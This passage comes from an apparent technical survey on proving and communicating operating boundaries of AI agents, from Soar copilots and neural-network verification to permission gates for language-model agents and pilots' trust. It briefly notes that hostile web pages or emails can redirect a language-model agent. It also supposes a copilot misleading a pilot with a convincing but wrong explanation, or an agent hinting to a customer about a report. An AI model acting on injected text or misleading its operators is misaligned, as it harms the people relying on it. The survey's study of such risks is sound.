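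Ganeriwala and colleagues conclude that the agent learned the pilot's preferences, but the published details conflict. In the description of the trials, the scripted pilot wanted a warning for every error of 9 or more, which contradicts the table for GPS and the inertial unit at level 2. The agent also had a score of 0.95 for warning about low errors of the inertial unit, although the pilot wanted no warning for these in either description. The results show that feedback changes the agent's preferences, but they are weak evidence that it learned the right ones.

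Real pilots would also give less feedback than the script, which scored every decision, including decisions to stay silent. It is harder for a pilot to object to a missing warning than to reject an unwanted one. An agent that has wrongly learned to be silent at level 2 may stay silent, because it no longer gives the warnings from which it could learn. It also learns nothing when a pilot ignores a warning. Adapting to different pilots is left to future work, so the agent might apply a boundary learned from one pilot to the next.

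The three projects differ in what they proved:

| Learning agent | Proved | Only tested or simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, 2021 | Six requirements on the agent with its learned rules | Whether the learned timers improve flights |
| Copilot, 2023 | All the agent's requirements, with the learning function added | How quickly the preferences settle, and how many false alarms remain |
| Copilot, 2025 | Team requirements, provided that the pilot answers | The learned warnings and the automatic sensor switch |

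Davis reports in a summary that the team proved each requirement of the 2023 copilot agent after adding the learning function, but does not specify whether the model contained a trained agent with fixed preferences or one that could still learn. The proof covers all outcomes of learning if the agent could still learn, but only one if its preferences were fixed.

The AGREE model of the 2025 copilot includes the exchange of warnings and answers but not the effect of an answer on later warnings. The rules for the normal and safety ranges are guarantees in the agent's contract. The team proof assumes these guarantees hold, so someone still has to check that the Soar program follows them. The researchers observed the learned behaviour only in the X-Plane flight simulator.

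Engineers who want a guarantee for a learning agent have three options. They can prove that the required property holds for everything the agent could learn, repeat the check after each change, or prevent learning from affecting safety decisions.

### Proving the property for every possible outcome

The 2025 copilot is well suited to a proof that covers all outcomes. With three sensors and two levels, it learns six yes-or-no entries, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible tables. Engineers can cover them all without building and checking 64 agents. They represent the entries as six true-or-false variables and leave their values open, and the checker then tests every combination. The model can omit the numerical preferences, because an agent that always chooses the higher one behaves according to one of the 64 tables.

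The engineers must also decide whether the entries can change during a run. If the entries stay fixed, a proof covers any agent that stops learning before takeoff. If they can change at every step, the proof also covers agents that learn in flight or sometimes choose at random. The model with changing entries includes every run of the model with fixed entries, so its proved boundary is the same or narrower.

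The result depends on the property:

- **"The agent always warns in the safety range."** This holds for all 64 tables if the program implements the fixed rule correctly, because that rule doesn't use the table.
- **"The agent warns about every GPS error at level 2."** This fails for the 32 tables in which the entry is "do not warn", and the counterexample shows one of them. If the property covers all three sensors, only eight tables satisfy it.
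- **The team requirement with three excuses for using an unreliable sensor.** Here the result depends on what "unreliable" means.

Suppose that the designers call a sensor unreliable if its error is at level 2 or above, and that the agent has learned not to warn about GPS at level 2. At that level, the agent gives no warning for the pilot to answer, and GPS remains in use. If another sensor is reliable, none of the exceptions applies after the first step, so the requirement fails. Suppose instead that "unreliable" means the agent's own assessment, and that this assessment follows the learned table. The requirement then holds, but only because the agent now counts a level 2 GPS error as acceptable, so the same wording guarantees less than it did before. Designers can prevent this by defining terms such as "unreliable" by the size of the error.

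The 2025 contract requires the agent to assess a sensor as reliable in the normal range and unreliable in the safety range. If no other guarantee restricts the agent's assessment at levels 1 and 2, a team proof based on this contract holds whatever assessment the agent learns for those levels.

The pilot in the published table wants GPS warnings at level 1 but not at level 2. A proof that assumed every pilot who wants a warning at level 1 also wants one at level 2 would therefore not cover that pilot, although the assumption would reduce the possible combinations for each sensor from four to three and the number of tables from 64 to 27.

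The number of possible tables grows quickly as the agent learns in more detail. Neogi and colleagues report in the 2025 overview that the copilot gave fewer false alarms when it could learn different preferences for different phases of flight. With three phases, each table would have 18 entries, and there would be 262,144 possible tables. The checker could still cover them in one run, though it might need more time and memory. Engineers could try this on the real design because the project's public repository, Loonwerks' *AHMIIAS*, contains the three-sensor agents and the translator from Soar to nuXmv.

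Chunks are harder to cover in advance because they do not fill in a fixed table. If a chunk only ranks operators that the agent already proposes, the model can cover it by allowing any of them to be selected. It must also allow for none being selected, because some Soar preferences exclude an operator altogether. A chunk that proposes something new is covered only if the designers foresaw it. For the drone, they could let the model use any timer of one, two, four or eight minutes. A proof for everything the agent could learn always gives the boundary of the worst agent that learning could produce, which here uses the eight-minute timer. The link would therefore have to fail seven minutes before a populated area, even if the real agent has learned to use two minutes.

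### Repeating the check after each change

Checking the agent after it has learned gives a boundary at least as wide as checking every agent that learning could produce. *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents* describes this approach for cockpit checklists. A Soar agent learns offline which path through a checklist is best, and the system generates new rules from that path. The agent in flight receives these rules only after formal verification. The drone researchers also checked their agent after it had learned.

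This works well between flights, but in the air a 21-second check would take up about a third of the minute that the drone is allowed to spend over a populated area without a link. Holding back an unchecked chunk does not solve the problem, because the agent has already resolved the impasse in its subgoal and acts on the result whether or not it stores the chunk. To get a guarantee for that first occasion, engineers have to model the reasoning in subgoals, which the 2018 translator left out.

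The drone agent records the situation each time it turns back, so that other drones can improve their decisions. If a fleet used these records to update its rules, one flight could require checking every drone again.

Reinforcement learning changes an agent's preferences after every reward, but an agent that always takes the action with the higher preference behaves differently only when one preference overtakes another, so the check needs repeating only then. For the copilot, engineers could check all 64 tables before the first flight, store the acceptable ones and make the agent refuse any update that leads to a table outside that set. If every GPS error at level 2 must produce a warning, the agent would keep that entry at "warn" however often the pilot rejected the warning. This seems the best arrangement for such a small table, because the agent can keep learning in flight without a new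 proof.

### Keeping learning away from safety decisions

The fixed rules for the normal and safety ranges are meant to confine learning to preferences. If nothing the agent learns can affect a property, a proof of that property does not need to cover learning. But this separation is easy to lose. Neogi and colleagues mention in the 2025 overview that the copilot also used learned preferences to decide when to disable a sensor that seemed faulty, so learning influenced which sensor the aircraft used as well as how often the pilot heard a warning.

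Even learning that affects only warnings can change how much time the pilot has to answer. In the study, level 2 begins at an error of 9. Suppose, for illustration, that the error grows by one unit per second, the safety range begins at 12, and the aircraft must change sensors before the error reaches 15. An agent that warns from level 2 gives the pilot six seconds, while one that has learned to stay silent until the safety range gives three. A pilot who needs five seconds would answer in time with the first agent but too late with the second, although both obey the rule for the safety range. With the second agent, the automatic switch after five seconds without an answer would also come too late.

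To rule this out, the designers can check whether the deadline holds with all six entries set to "do not warn". An earlier warning can only give this pilot more time, so if the deadline holds for that table, it holds for the other 63 possible tables. If the deadline doesn't hold, the safety range has to begin at a smaller error, which leaves less for the pilot to decide.

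## Agents built on neural networks and language models

An engineer can learn when a Soar copilot warns the pilot by reading the conditions of its warning rule. A neural network has no such rule and instead calculates its output through layers of simple arithmetic, using numbers called parameters that training has adjusted. Even a small network has thousands of parameters, and nobody can find its operating boundary by reading them.

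Neural networks are easier to verify than Soar agents in one respect. A network is already an exact mathematical function, and checking tools can load it from a standard file, so engineers avoid the translation step that caused many errors with Soar rules.

### Proving a property for a whole region of inputs

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual form of the problem. For a network Φ, a set X of inputs and a set S of unsafe outputs, a tool has to show that

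Φ(x) ∉ S for every x in X.

For a warning agent, X could be a range of position errors, and S the outputs that give no warning.

Take a tiny network with one input x, the size of the error. It calculates

y = ReLU(x − 2) − 0.5 ReLU(x − 6)

and warns the pilot when y is at least 1. ReLU is a common building block of neural networks that replaces negative values by zero and leaves other values unchanged. Does the agent warn for every x from 3 to 10? The simplest method calculates the lowest and highest possible value of each part:

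1. x − 2 is between 1 and 8, so ReLU(x − 2) is too.
2. x − 6 is between −3 and 4, so ReLU(x − 6) is between 0 and 4.
3. The lowest possible y is therefore 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.

This is below 1, so the proof fails. Yet the agent does warn over the whole range. The calculation combined the first part's value at x = 3 with the second part's value at x = 10, and no single error produces both. Splitting the range at 6 solves the problem:

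| Range of x | ReLU(x − 2) | ReLU(x − 6) | Bounds on y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 10 | 1 to 8 | 0 to 4 | −1 to 8 | Not proved |
| 3 to 6 | 1 to 4 | 0 | 1 to 4 | Always warns |
| 6 to 10 | 4 to 8 | 0 to 4 | 2 to 8 | Always warns |

A region that a tool fails to prove safe may therefore still be safe. To show that a region is unsafe, the tool has to find an actual input that violates the property, such as x = 2.5, where y is only 0.5.

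Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes how leading tools bound the output by linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers. In the example, ReLU(x − 6) stays at zero from x = 3 to x = 6 and then rises to 4 at x = 10, so it never exceeds the straight line 4(x − 3)/7 over that range. It follows that y is at least (x − 2) − 2(x − 3)/7. Because both parts still depend on the same x, they combine into (5x − 8)/7, which is at least 1 whenever x is at least 3, so the proof succeeds in one step.

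For larger networks, linear bounds are often too loose as well, so the tools combine them with branch and bound. They calculate bounds, split the undecided regions, and repeat until they have proved the property for every region or found a counterexample.

The same procedure can map a boundary. Suppose the designers don't know where the agent starts to warn. They begin with the range from 0 to 10 and keep halving whatever is undecided, using the simple bounds:

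| Range of x | Bounds on y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | −2 to 8 | Undecided |
| 5 to 10 | 1 to 8 | Always warns |
| 0 to 5 | 0 to 3 | Undecided |
| 0 to 2.5 | 0 to 0.5 | Never warns |
| 2.5 to 5 | 0.5 to 3 | Undecided |
| 3.75 to 5 | 1.75 to 3 | Always warns |
| 2.5 to 3.75 | 0.5 to 1.75 | Undecided |

After three rounds of halving, the designers know that the agent always warns at 3.75 or above and never warns at 2.5 or below. Further halving narrows the gap around the true boundary at 3. Unlike bisection between single values, this method can't miss a failure inside a proved piece, because each proof covers every value in the piece.

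With several inputs, the pieces are boxes. Ten slices for each of five inputs give 100,000 boxes, and an image with thousands of inputs would give far too many to check. Tools can instead split on individual neurons, the units that apply ReLU. For x from 3 to 10, ReLU(x − 2) always equals x − 2, but ReLU(x − 6) is zero up to x = 6 and positive above it. Treating these two cases separately gives the same split at 6. A network with n neurons that are undecided in this way may need up to 2ⁿ cases. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows polynomially with the size of the network.

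### Networks the tools can handle

Developers of these tools compare them in an annual competition. The best tool of 2026, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The same tool won in 2025, when the main track had 16 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 24 sets.

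The networks vary greatly in size:

| Network | Task | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advise aircraft to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 |
| Taxiing controller | Steer an aircraft along a taxiway | 203,000 | 4 |
| Vision transformers | Classify small images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16 | Classify photographs | 138 million | 150,528 |

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. For example, in some of the 18 problems for VGGNet16, only a single pixel of a photograph changes. The transformers, which belong to the same family as language models, are small because their designers removed layers to make verification feasible.

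The size of the region a proof covers matters just as much. One set of problems tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof shows that the network is stable around one image, but a pilot can't use it to determine in which weather or light the network works.

The taxiing controller's developers got closer to such conditions by attaching a second network that generates camera images from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. A proof about the combined network covers a range of positions and headings instead of a range of pixel values, which is much more like an operating boundary. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

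Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but a network designed for a wider proved region may be less accurate inside it. Ladner and colleagues include image classifiers trained this way. One that has to tolerate changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness scale in every pixel classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the result stable for 66%. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for the same type of network were 57% and 35%.

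The tools themselves contain errors. The organisers counted the results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample: 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. They listed none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. In the long term, the organisers want every tool to output a proof that another program can check.

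Rounding can also cause errors, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers when they run a network. A result very close to the boundary can change as a result. In the example, an error of 3 gives exactly y = 1, so even slight rounding could suppress the warning. Designers should therefore set the stated limit slightly above 3.

### Networks in a closed loop with a physical system

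So far, the network receives an input and gives an output, and the proof ends there. When a network steers an aircraft, its output changes the aircraft's position, which becomes part of the next input. Akinwande and colleagues describe such a system by

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (F(xₜ) + B u(xₜ) + ε) δ.

Here xₜ is the state at step t, F describes how the system moves by itself, u is the network, B determines how the network's output acts on the system, ε is a disturbance within known limits, and δ is the length of a step. The system must usually reach a goal and avoid unsafe states on the way.

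Small inaccuracies in the calculated range can build up over the steps. Suppose an aircraft is 0 to 2 metres to the right of its route, and the controller halves the distance at every step. After one step, the true range is 0 to 1 metre. A tool that bounds the position and the correction separately adds the position range, 0 to 2, and the correction range, −1 to 0, and gets −1 to 2. After another step, it gets −2 to 2.5, while the true range has shrunk to 0 to 0.5. The calculated range keeps growing until it includes unsafe positions, even though the aircraft is approaching its route.

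Akinwande and colleagues avoid much of this by applying linear bounds to the network and the physical system together, which preserves the link between position and correction from step to step. If the bounds are too loose, their tool, CLIPPER, can split individual neurons as well as the range of states at any step. They tested it on 12 problems from a 2025 competition. The requirement is false in four of these, and CLIPPER proved it in six of the other eight. It took half a second to prove a cruise control problem over 50 steps and more than 14 minutes to prove a navigation problem.

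The two remaining problems were a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a spacecraft docking manoeuvre with only four. None of the other five tools in the comparison could prove them either. As in the example with one input, a failed proof doesn't imply that these systems are unsafe. All the proofs treat time as a series of steps, so they don't cover what happens between steps. They also don't include a human operator, although a pilot's inputs could perhaps be modelled as a disturbance with known limits.

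*Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (2020) considers agents built from ReLU networks in environments where the same action can have more than one result. It proves that whether such a system can ever reach a given state is undecidable, so no tool can answer the question for every system of this kind. The question becomes decidable for a limited number of steps, though the worst case still takes an extremely large amount of computation. As with the hybrid automata described earlier, undecidability therefore matters less for a takeoff than for an agent that runs for days.

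### Permission and competence in language-model agents

Region proofs are hard to apply to language models, whose inputs are sequences of tokens (words or parts of words). *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. A tool that can only observe inputs and outputs may have to test every one, so the paper recommends restricting proofs to sets of inputs with a formal description, such as all sentences that fit a pattern.

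Another approach is to work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside a network. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns small networks that recognise certain sentences, such as questions about whether a chatbot is human. The researchers reworded each sentence in many ways without changing its meaning and drew the smallest box around the resulting embeddings. The tools then had to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. The box only approximates the sentence's meaning, because it may leave out rewordings that nobody tried and may contain points that correspond to no sentence.

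Proofs about the internals of language models are still limited. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on the behaviour of single attention layers in GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. These bounds fall far short of a proof about the text GPT-2 writes, and current agents use much larger models.

It helps to distinguish two limits on an agent that acts through a language model. The limit of permission determines which actions the agent can carry out. The limit of competence determines the conditions in which it chooses well among those actions.

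Suppose a language model replaces the Soar agent in the air taxi. It can request a change of sensor, but a small separate program, the gate, carries out the change only if the pilot has agreed. Engineers can check the gate in the same way as the toy copilot in the first section, using a formal model in which the language model may request anything at any time. A successful check proves that no sensor change happens without the pilot's agreement, whatever the language model produces. It doesn't prove that the agent recommends the right sensor or warns the pilot when GPS fails. Although the gate can block a bad request, it can't supply a missing warning.

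*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) gives a general argument for gates of this kind. Conventional software follows a plan that exists before deployment, so engineers can analyse it. An agent based on a language model makes its plans while it runs, so engineers would have to prove that every plan it might make is safe. Foster expects this to be intractable, or possible only in a trivial sense. The alternative is to enforce the important rules in a small, trusted mechanism outside the model and to verify that mechanism.

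An agent can fail at its task without exceeding its permissions. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, describe an agent that checked a Vietnamese bank's new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. In a trial without real consequences, it missed two matches because a faulty rule for converting names removed the accents from Vietnamese letters. The agent was supposed to check names, so no limit on its actions would have prevented the mistake.

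The limits of an agent's competence are also hard to find by testing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the abilities of language-model agents as "jagged", meaning that, compared with people, they are very good in some areas and weaker in others. Success on a hard task therefore doesn't guarantee success on an easier one. Bisection relies on this guarantee, so it can't be used to find where such an agent stops being competent.

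### Operational envelopes proposed in 2026

Several proposals from 2026 try to define formally where a language-model agent may operate. Tuan and Sanyal offer the most explicit definition. Their operational envelope has five parts:

- the actions the agent may perform
- the subjects it may deal with
- safety properties that must always hold
- legal rules that apply to its decisions
- its level of autonomy, from making suggestions to acting alone and reporting afterwards

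For example, an agent that looks for money laundering may be allowed to flag a transaction, file a report or pass the case to a person, but not to approve a loan. It must never tell customers that it has reported them. A run is inside the envelope if every step uses a permitted action, stays within the permitted subjects, and satisfies all the safety properties and legal rules.

This defines an envelope clearly, but Tuan and Sanyal don't prove that any agent stays inside one. They list five levels of evidence, from simulation to mathematical proof, but used only simulation. They had language models generate 1,800 test scenarios from a structured description of each industry and from three simpler sources. The scenarios from the structured descriptions covered 48% of a checklist of 125 legal requirements, well short of the 95% their standard requires. Scenarios built around imaginary users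 covered 33%. When they planted 25 faults in agents, the scenarios from the structured descriptions exposed 40% of them.

An agent needs to pass 95% of its scenarios for full approval, and none did. Even a pass would be weak evidence of where an agent's operating boundary lies, because the failures in the remaining 5% could all involve the same legal rule. A language model also judged the results, and Tuan founded the company whose platform the study evaluates. The two researchers acknowledge most of these weaknesses, and also that their approval thresholds have not been compared with real incident rates.

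One of their example properties requires that a report "eventually" follow a transaction above $10,000. A monitor can enforce this property only if the report has a deadline, as with the pilot's answer to a warning.

Other proposals focus on rules that a program can check exactly. In *Soteria* (2026), each of the agent's tools has a contract, and further rules apply to the record of tool calls. One rule allows the agent to cancel a reservation only if it has already looked up that reservation. This safety property is precise, but an agent can satisfy it by looking up the wrong reservation and then cancelling it.

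In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), people finalize the rules before the system consults any language model. Each check can pass an action, reject it or escalate it, and the system can't approve a state that breaks a rule, whatever the language model recommends. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists five kinds of rules suited to automatic checking, including spending limits and forbidden tools. It provides a machine-checked proof for the basic case, in which the agent acts one step at a time. It also specifies extensions for simultaneous actions and incomplete information but does not yet prove them. A human-agent team would need both extensions, since the pilot and the agent act at the same time and neither has complete information.

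The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) adds limits that change with the circumstances. One check determines whether the agent may act at all in the current conditions. If it may, an "autonomy envelope" sets its level of autonomy, the tools it may use, and how long it may run before the next checkpoint. For example, an air-taxi agent flying between tall buildings could lose permission to switch sensors by itself but still be allowed to recommend a switch. The check returns only yes or no, although the information behind it may be uncertain. If the system misjudges the conditions, it will correctly enforce an envelope that doesn't fit them.

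### The value of formal limits and the problem of specification

The best argument for formal limits is that they don't depend on the language model. Engineers can replace the model without repeating the proof, as long as the gate and its rules stay the same. By contrast, when a Soar agent learns a new rule, it may need to be checked again. The limits also hold under attack. Foster explains that a language model processes instructions and other text in the same way, so a hostile web page or email can redirect the agent. If the gate's only inputs are the requested action and the pilot's answer, an attacker may change the agent's requests but can't change which actions the gate permits.

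The main objection is that these limits leave out much of what people want from an agent. Foster notes that people usually state an agent's goals incompletely and in ordinary language. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) argues that the specification of a language-model agent takes shape only while the agent runs, whereas designers of conventional software fix it in advance. If so, nobody can write down beforehand all the properties that a proof would need. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) also lists, among the current challenges for verifying neural networks in general, the limited range of properties that tools can express.

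The rule against telling customers about a report is hard to enforce fully with a gate. The gate can block the agent from sending the report to the customer, but the agent could still hint at it, for example by advising the customer to withdraw money soon. Recognising every hint requires understanding the message, and a second language model that does this would itself need verifying.

Tuan and Sanyal argue that verification is also difficult because reasoning with contracts assumes deterministic components, while a language model can respond differently to the same message. This seems mistaken, since a contract can allow more than one response. The pilot's contract in the air-taxi proof, for example, allows either "agree" or "disagree". The real problem is that engineers can put almost nothing in the language model's guarantee except that it will produce some text.

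The objection doesn't apply equally to all properties. Tuan and Sanyal mention the requirement that an agent never approves a loan to an applicant whose debts are too high relative to income. A gate can enforce this rule exactly because the rule compares two numbers, but the gate can't ensure that the agent read the income correctly from a scanned payslip. Designers can often divide a requirement this way, proving the part about numbers and actions and testing the part about understanding. The manual should then state which part has been proved, because the claim that "the agent never approves an excessive loan" may be false if the agent misreads the income.

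In a human-agent team, a copilot affects the flight both through its own actions and through what it tells the pilot, and a gate on its actions doesn't control what it says. If a language-model copilot explains convincingly but wrongly that lidar is more accurate than GPS, the pilot may agree to a sensor change. The gate then carries out the change without violating the property "no sensor change without the pilot's agreement". Designers could reduce this risk by limiting safety messages to fixed sentences that an ordinary program fills in from the sensor readings, such as "GPS differs from both other sensors by 40 metres". Engineers could verify that program, but the pilot would lose the freely worded explanations that are a main reason for using a language model.

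## Giving the boundary to the human operator, and whether this supports trust

A proved limit matters in flight only if it affects what the pilot does. According to the 2018 takeoff study, trusting an agent requires understanding its full capabilities, including its boundaries. This could mean that pilots who know the boundary trust the agent more, or that they trust it where it is reliable. These claims differ, because a pilot who learns that a copilot fails between tall buildings should trust it less there.

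### Calibrated trust

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Trust is calibrated if it matches what the automation can do. People who overtrust automation rely on it for tasks it can't handle, and people who trust it too little ("distrust") reject help they could have used. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Workers in some paper mills distrusted automatic controllers and rejected them.

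An operator's trust can match an agent's average reliability and still be too high or too low in each situation. Suppose a copilot's sensor advice is correct 99% of the time on open routes and 61% of the time between tall buildings, and the pilot flies equally often in both. A pilot who expects it to be correct 80% of the time has the right average, but undertrusts it on open routes and overtrusts it between buildings. Lee and See use "specificity" for the degree to which trust follows such differences between functions, situations and moments. An operating boundary gives the pilot the information needed to adjust trust to these differences.

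Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when automation is too complex for people to understand completely, which doesn't fit well with the claim that trust requires full understanding. A pilot who knew the exact boundary could follow the agent inside it and take over outside it without needing much trust in the agent, but would still have to trust the engineers who calculated the boundary. Publishing a boundary therefore reduces the number of decisions that depend on trust in the agent, which may be more useful than increasing that trust.

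Researchers can measure reliance more directly than trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, quotes a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Experimenters can count instances of both, whereas a trust questionnaire records only what people report.

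### Five steps from a boundary to a safe decision

For a proved boundary to improve a pilot's decisions, five things have to happen.

1. **Engineers find the limit.** They may prove the wrong property, or a property that holds only because the model contains no relevant runs.
2. **The limit is true of the deployed system.** The real aircraft may have a delay that the model leaves out, or the agent may have learned something since the check. Run-time monitors can detect some of these differences.
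3. **The pilot learns the limit.** The description may be too long to remember, like the 107 groups of tolerated deviations in the network protocol example.
4. **The pilot recognises that the limit is near.** If the limit concerns how fast the GPS error is growing, a pilot who can't see this rate can't apply it.
5. **The pilot acts in time.** Lee and See point out that people may trust automation and intend to use it, yet lack the time to engage it. A pilot who intends to take over from an agent can run out of time in the same way.

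Formal verification covers the first step and part of the second. The other three depend on training, displays and people. If pilots succeed at each of these three steps nine times out of ten, given that the previous steps succeeded, they respect the limit only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time, even if the proof is perfect. Such failures are hard to notice in advance, because a pilot who never learned the limit flies like one who did until the agent reaches it.

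### Limits that people have to discover

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied which of an AI's limits people can learn from experience. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, and an AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers could instead press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting therefore earned more on average than computing only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The experimenters generated the task at random, so expertise didn't help, and workers could do well only by learning when Marvin failed.

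In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker first learned to reject Marvin's answers on small red circles, then wrongly trusted it on small blue ones, and understood the whole rule only after about 45 rounds. Pilots can't learn a copilot's limits this way, because the copilot would have to fail in flight for them to learn each one.

Workers earned more when the failures followed a simple rule with one condition, such as "red and square", than when the rule had two alternatives, such as "red and square, or small and circle". Their scores also generally fell when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider.

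How consistently Marvin's errors matched the stated region also mattered. When Marvin made mistakes only inside the region, but not on every object there, the share of workers who chose correctly rose over time. When it was wrong 85% of the time inside the region and 15% of the time outside, that share stayed near 50%. The payments may explain part of this. Outside the region, accepting earned an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when there were no errors there, so workers had little reason to trust Marvin there, even though accepting was the right choice.

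This result favours proved boundaries. If the proof is correct, all violations of the property lie outside the boundary, which is the easier pattern to learn. But if the model doesn't match the aircraft, errors can occur on both sides, a pattern that people in the experiment hardly learned.

The study has some weaknesses as evidence for pilots. Each version had only 25 workers, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude careless participants, which probably also excluded some who tried and failed to learn. They present the differences mainly in graphs, without effect sizes. More importantly, nobody told the workers the rule, so the experiment supports giving agents simple limits but doesn't test whether telling people the limits helps.

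Bansal and colleagues also recommend that updates avoid new errors in cases where users have learned to trust the system. They had found earlier that an update can make an AI more accurate but make the team perform worse. For a copilot that learns, a boundary that moves inwards is therefore more dangerous than one that moves outwards, because the pilot will keep relying on the agent in conditions where it no longer works.

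Seven years later, there is still little evidence about which kinds of limits people can learn. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few researchers have compared different patterns of AI errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people used an AI that drew diagrams and made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases, on either easier or harder tasks. People used the AI less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy tasks did not reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones. If pilots react similarly, a copilot's failure at a simple task won't warn them about its limits any more than a failure at a hard one.

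### Limits that people are told

Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested the effect of telling people about an AI's weak spots. They randomly assigned 225 people to one of three tasks and one of three conditions: no AI, an AI, or an AI with those weak spots described. Each person classified 30 items. The AI was correct on 95% of the 20 ordinary items, 40% of the five items of one difficult type, and 20% of the five items of another. In the third condition, each difficult item had a sentence beside it describing the weakness, such as that the model was 20% accurate for items of that type.

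| Task | Gain from the AI with descriptions, compared with no AI (95% interval) | Effect on the difficult items |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 6 to 22 percentage points | No significant difference |
| Classifying satellite images | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Identifying birds | 0 to 16 percentage points | Better than with the AI alone for one of the two types |

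The strongest evidence for disclosure concerns two similar kinds of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people without any AI, and the descriptions removed this harm. However, the group with descriptions was never significantly more accurate overall than the group with the AI alone. In the review task, people gained mainly by following the AI more on ordinary items, where no description appeared. They didn't make good use of the warnings, even though there were only two possible answers and choosing the opposite of the AI's answer would have been right 80% of the time when its accuracy was 20%.

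The software in this experiment did the fourth step for the user by identifying each difficult item. A manual that lists the same weak spots might help less. The descriptions had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it, or whether they would use it again. With about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it shows that reliance can change without a measurable change in stated trust.

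Training people beforehand has also had mixed results. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that finds groups of similar cases in which people rely on an AI too much or too little. A language model describes each group in words, then refines the description using examples from just inside and just outside the group. People learn these descriptions as rules in a training session before they start work.

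In a task of spotting traffic lights in unclear images, this training raised the team's accuracy by 5.2% compared with no training. All participants could see general information about how accurate people and the AI were, so the gain came from something more specific. In a second task, answering multiple-choice questions, the training had no effect. Showing people recommendations about when to use the AI, without training, made their results worse.

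In an earlier study by members of the same group, participants described the AI's weak areas in their own words, and only half did so accurately. Those who did performed significantly better afterwards. This fits the idea that knowing the limits improves reliance, although more careful participants may have been better at both describing the weak areas and doing the task. The study also shows that the third step can fail about half the time, even when people have just studied the examples.

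Information about the case at hand may be easier to use than general explanations. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways of presenting an AI's advice. When people saw the AI's confidence level, they followed its advice more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. People found written explanations helpful, but the explanations hardly changed how much they relied on the AI. A copilot's confidence display could help the pilot recognise that a limit is near. But the agent would have to calculate its confidence from its own sensors, so it could show high confidence in a wrong position.

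Explanations can even do harm. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote cover letters with an assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical text. Those given a description of the assistant's structure understood it better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more errors. Perhaps understanding the assistant made them feel less need to check it. A pilot's manual should therefore state where the copilot fails, since a description of how it works may only increase the pilot's confidence.

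Another problem is that people may rarely use what they know to overrule an agent. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with help from AI systems, and only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AI responses. This was mostly sensible, because people got just over a third of the questions right on their own, while the teams got 81.7% right. But some teams gave up a correct answer for an incorrect AI suggestion. The study recommends showing users the AI's successes and failures so far in each subject as they work, instead of only a summary beforehand.

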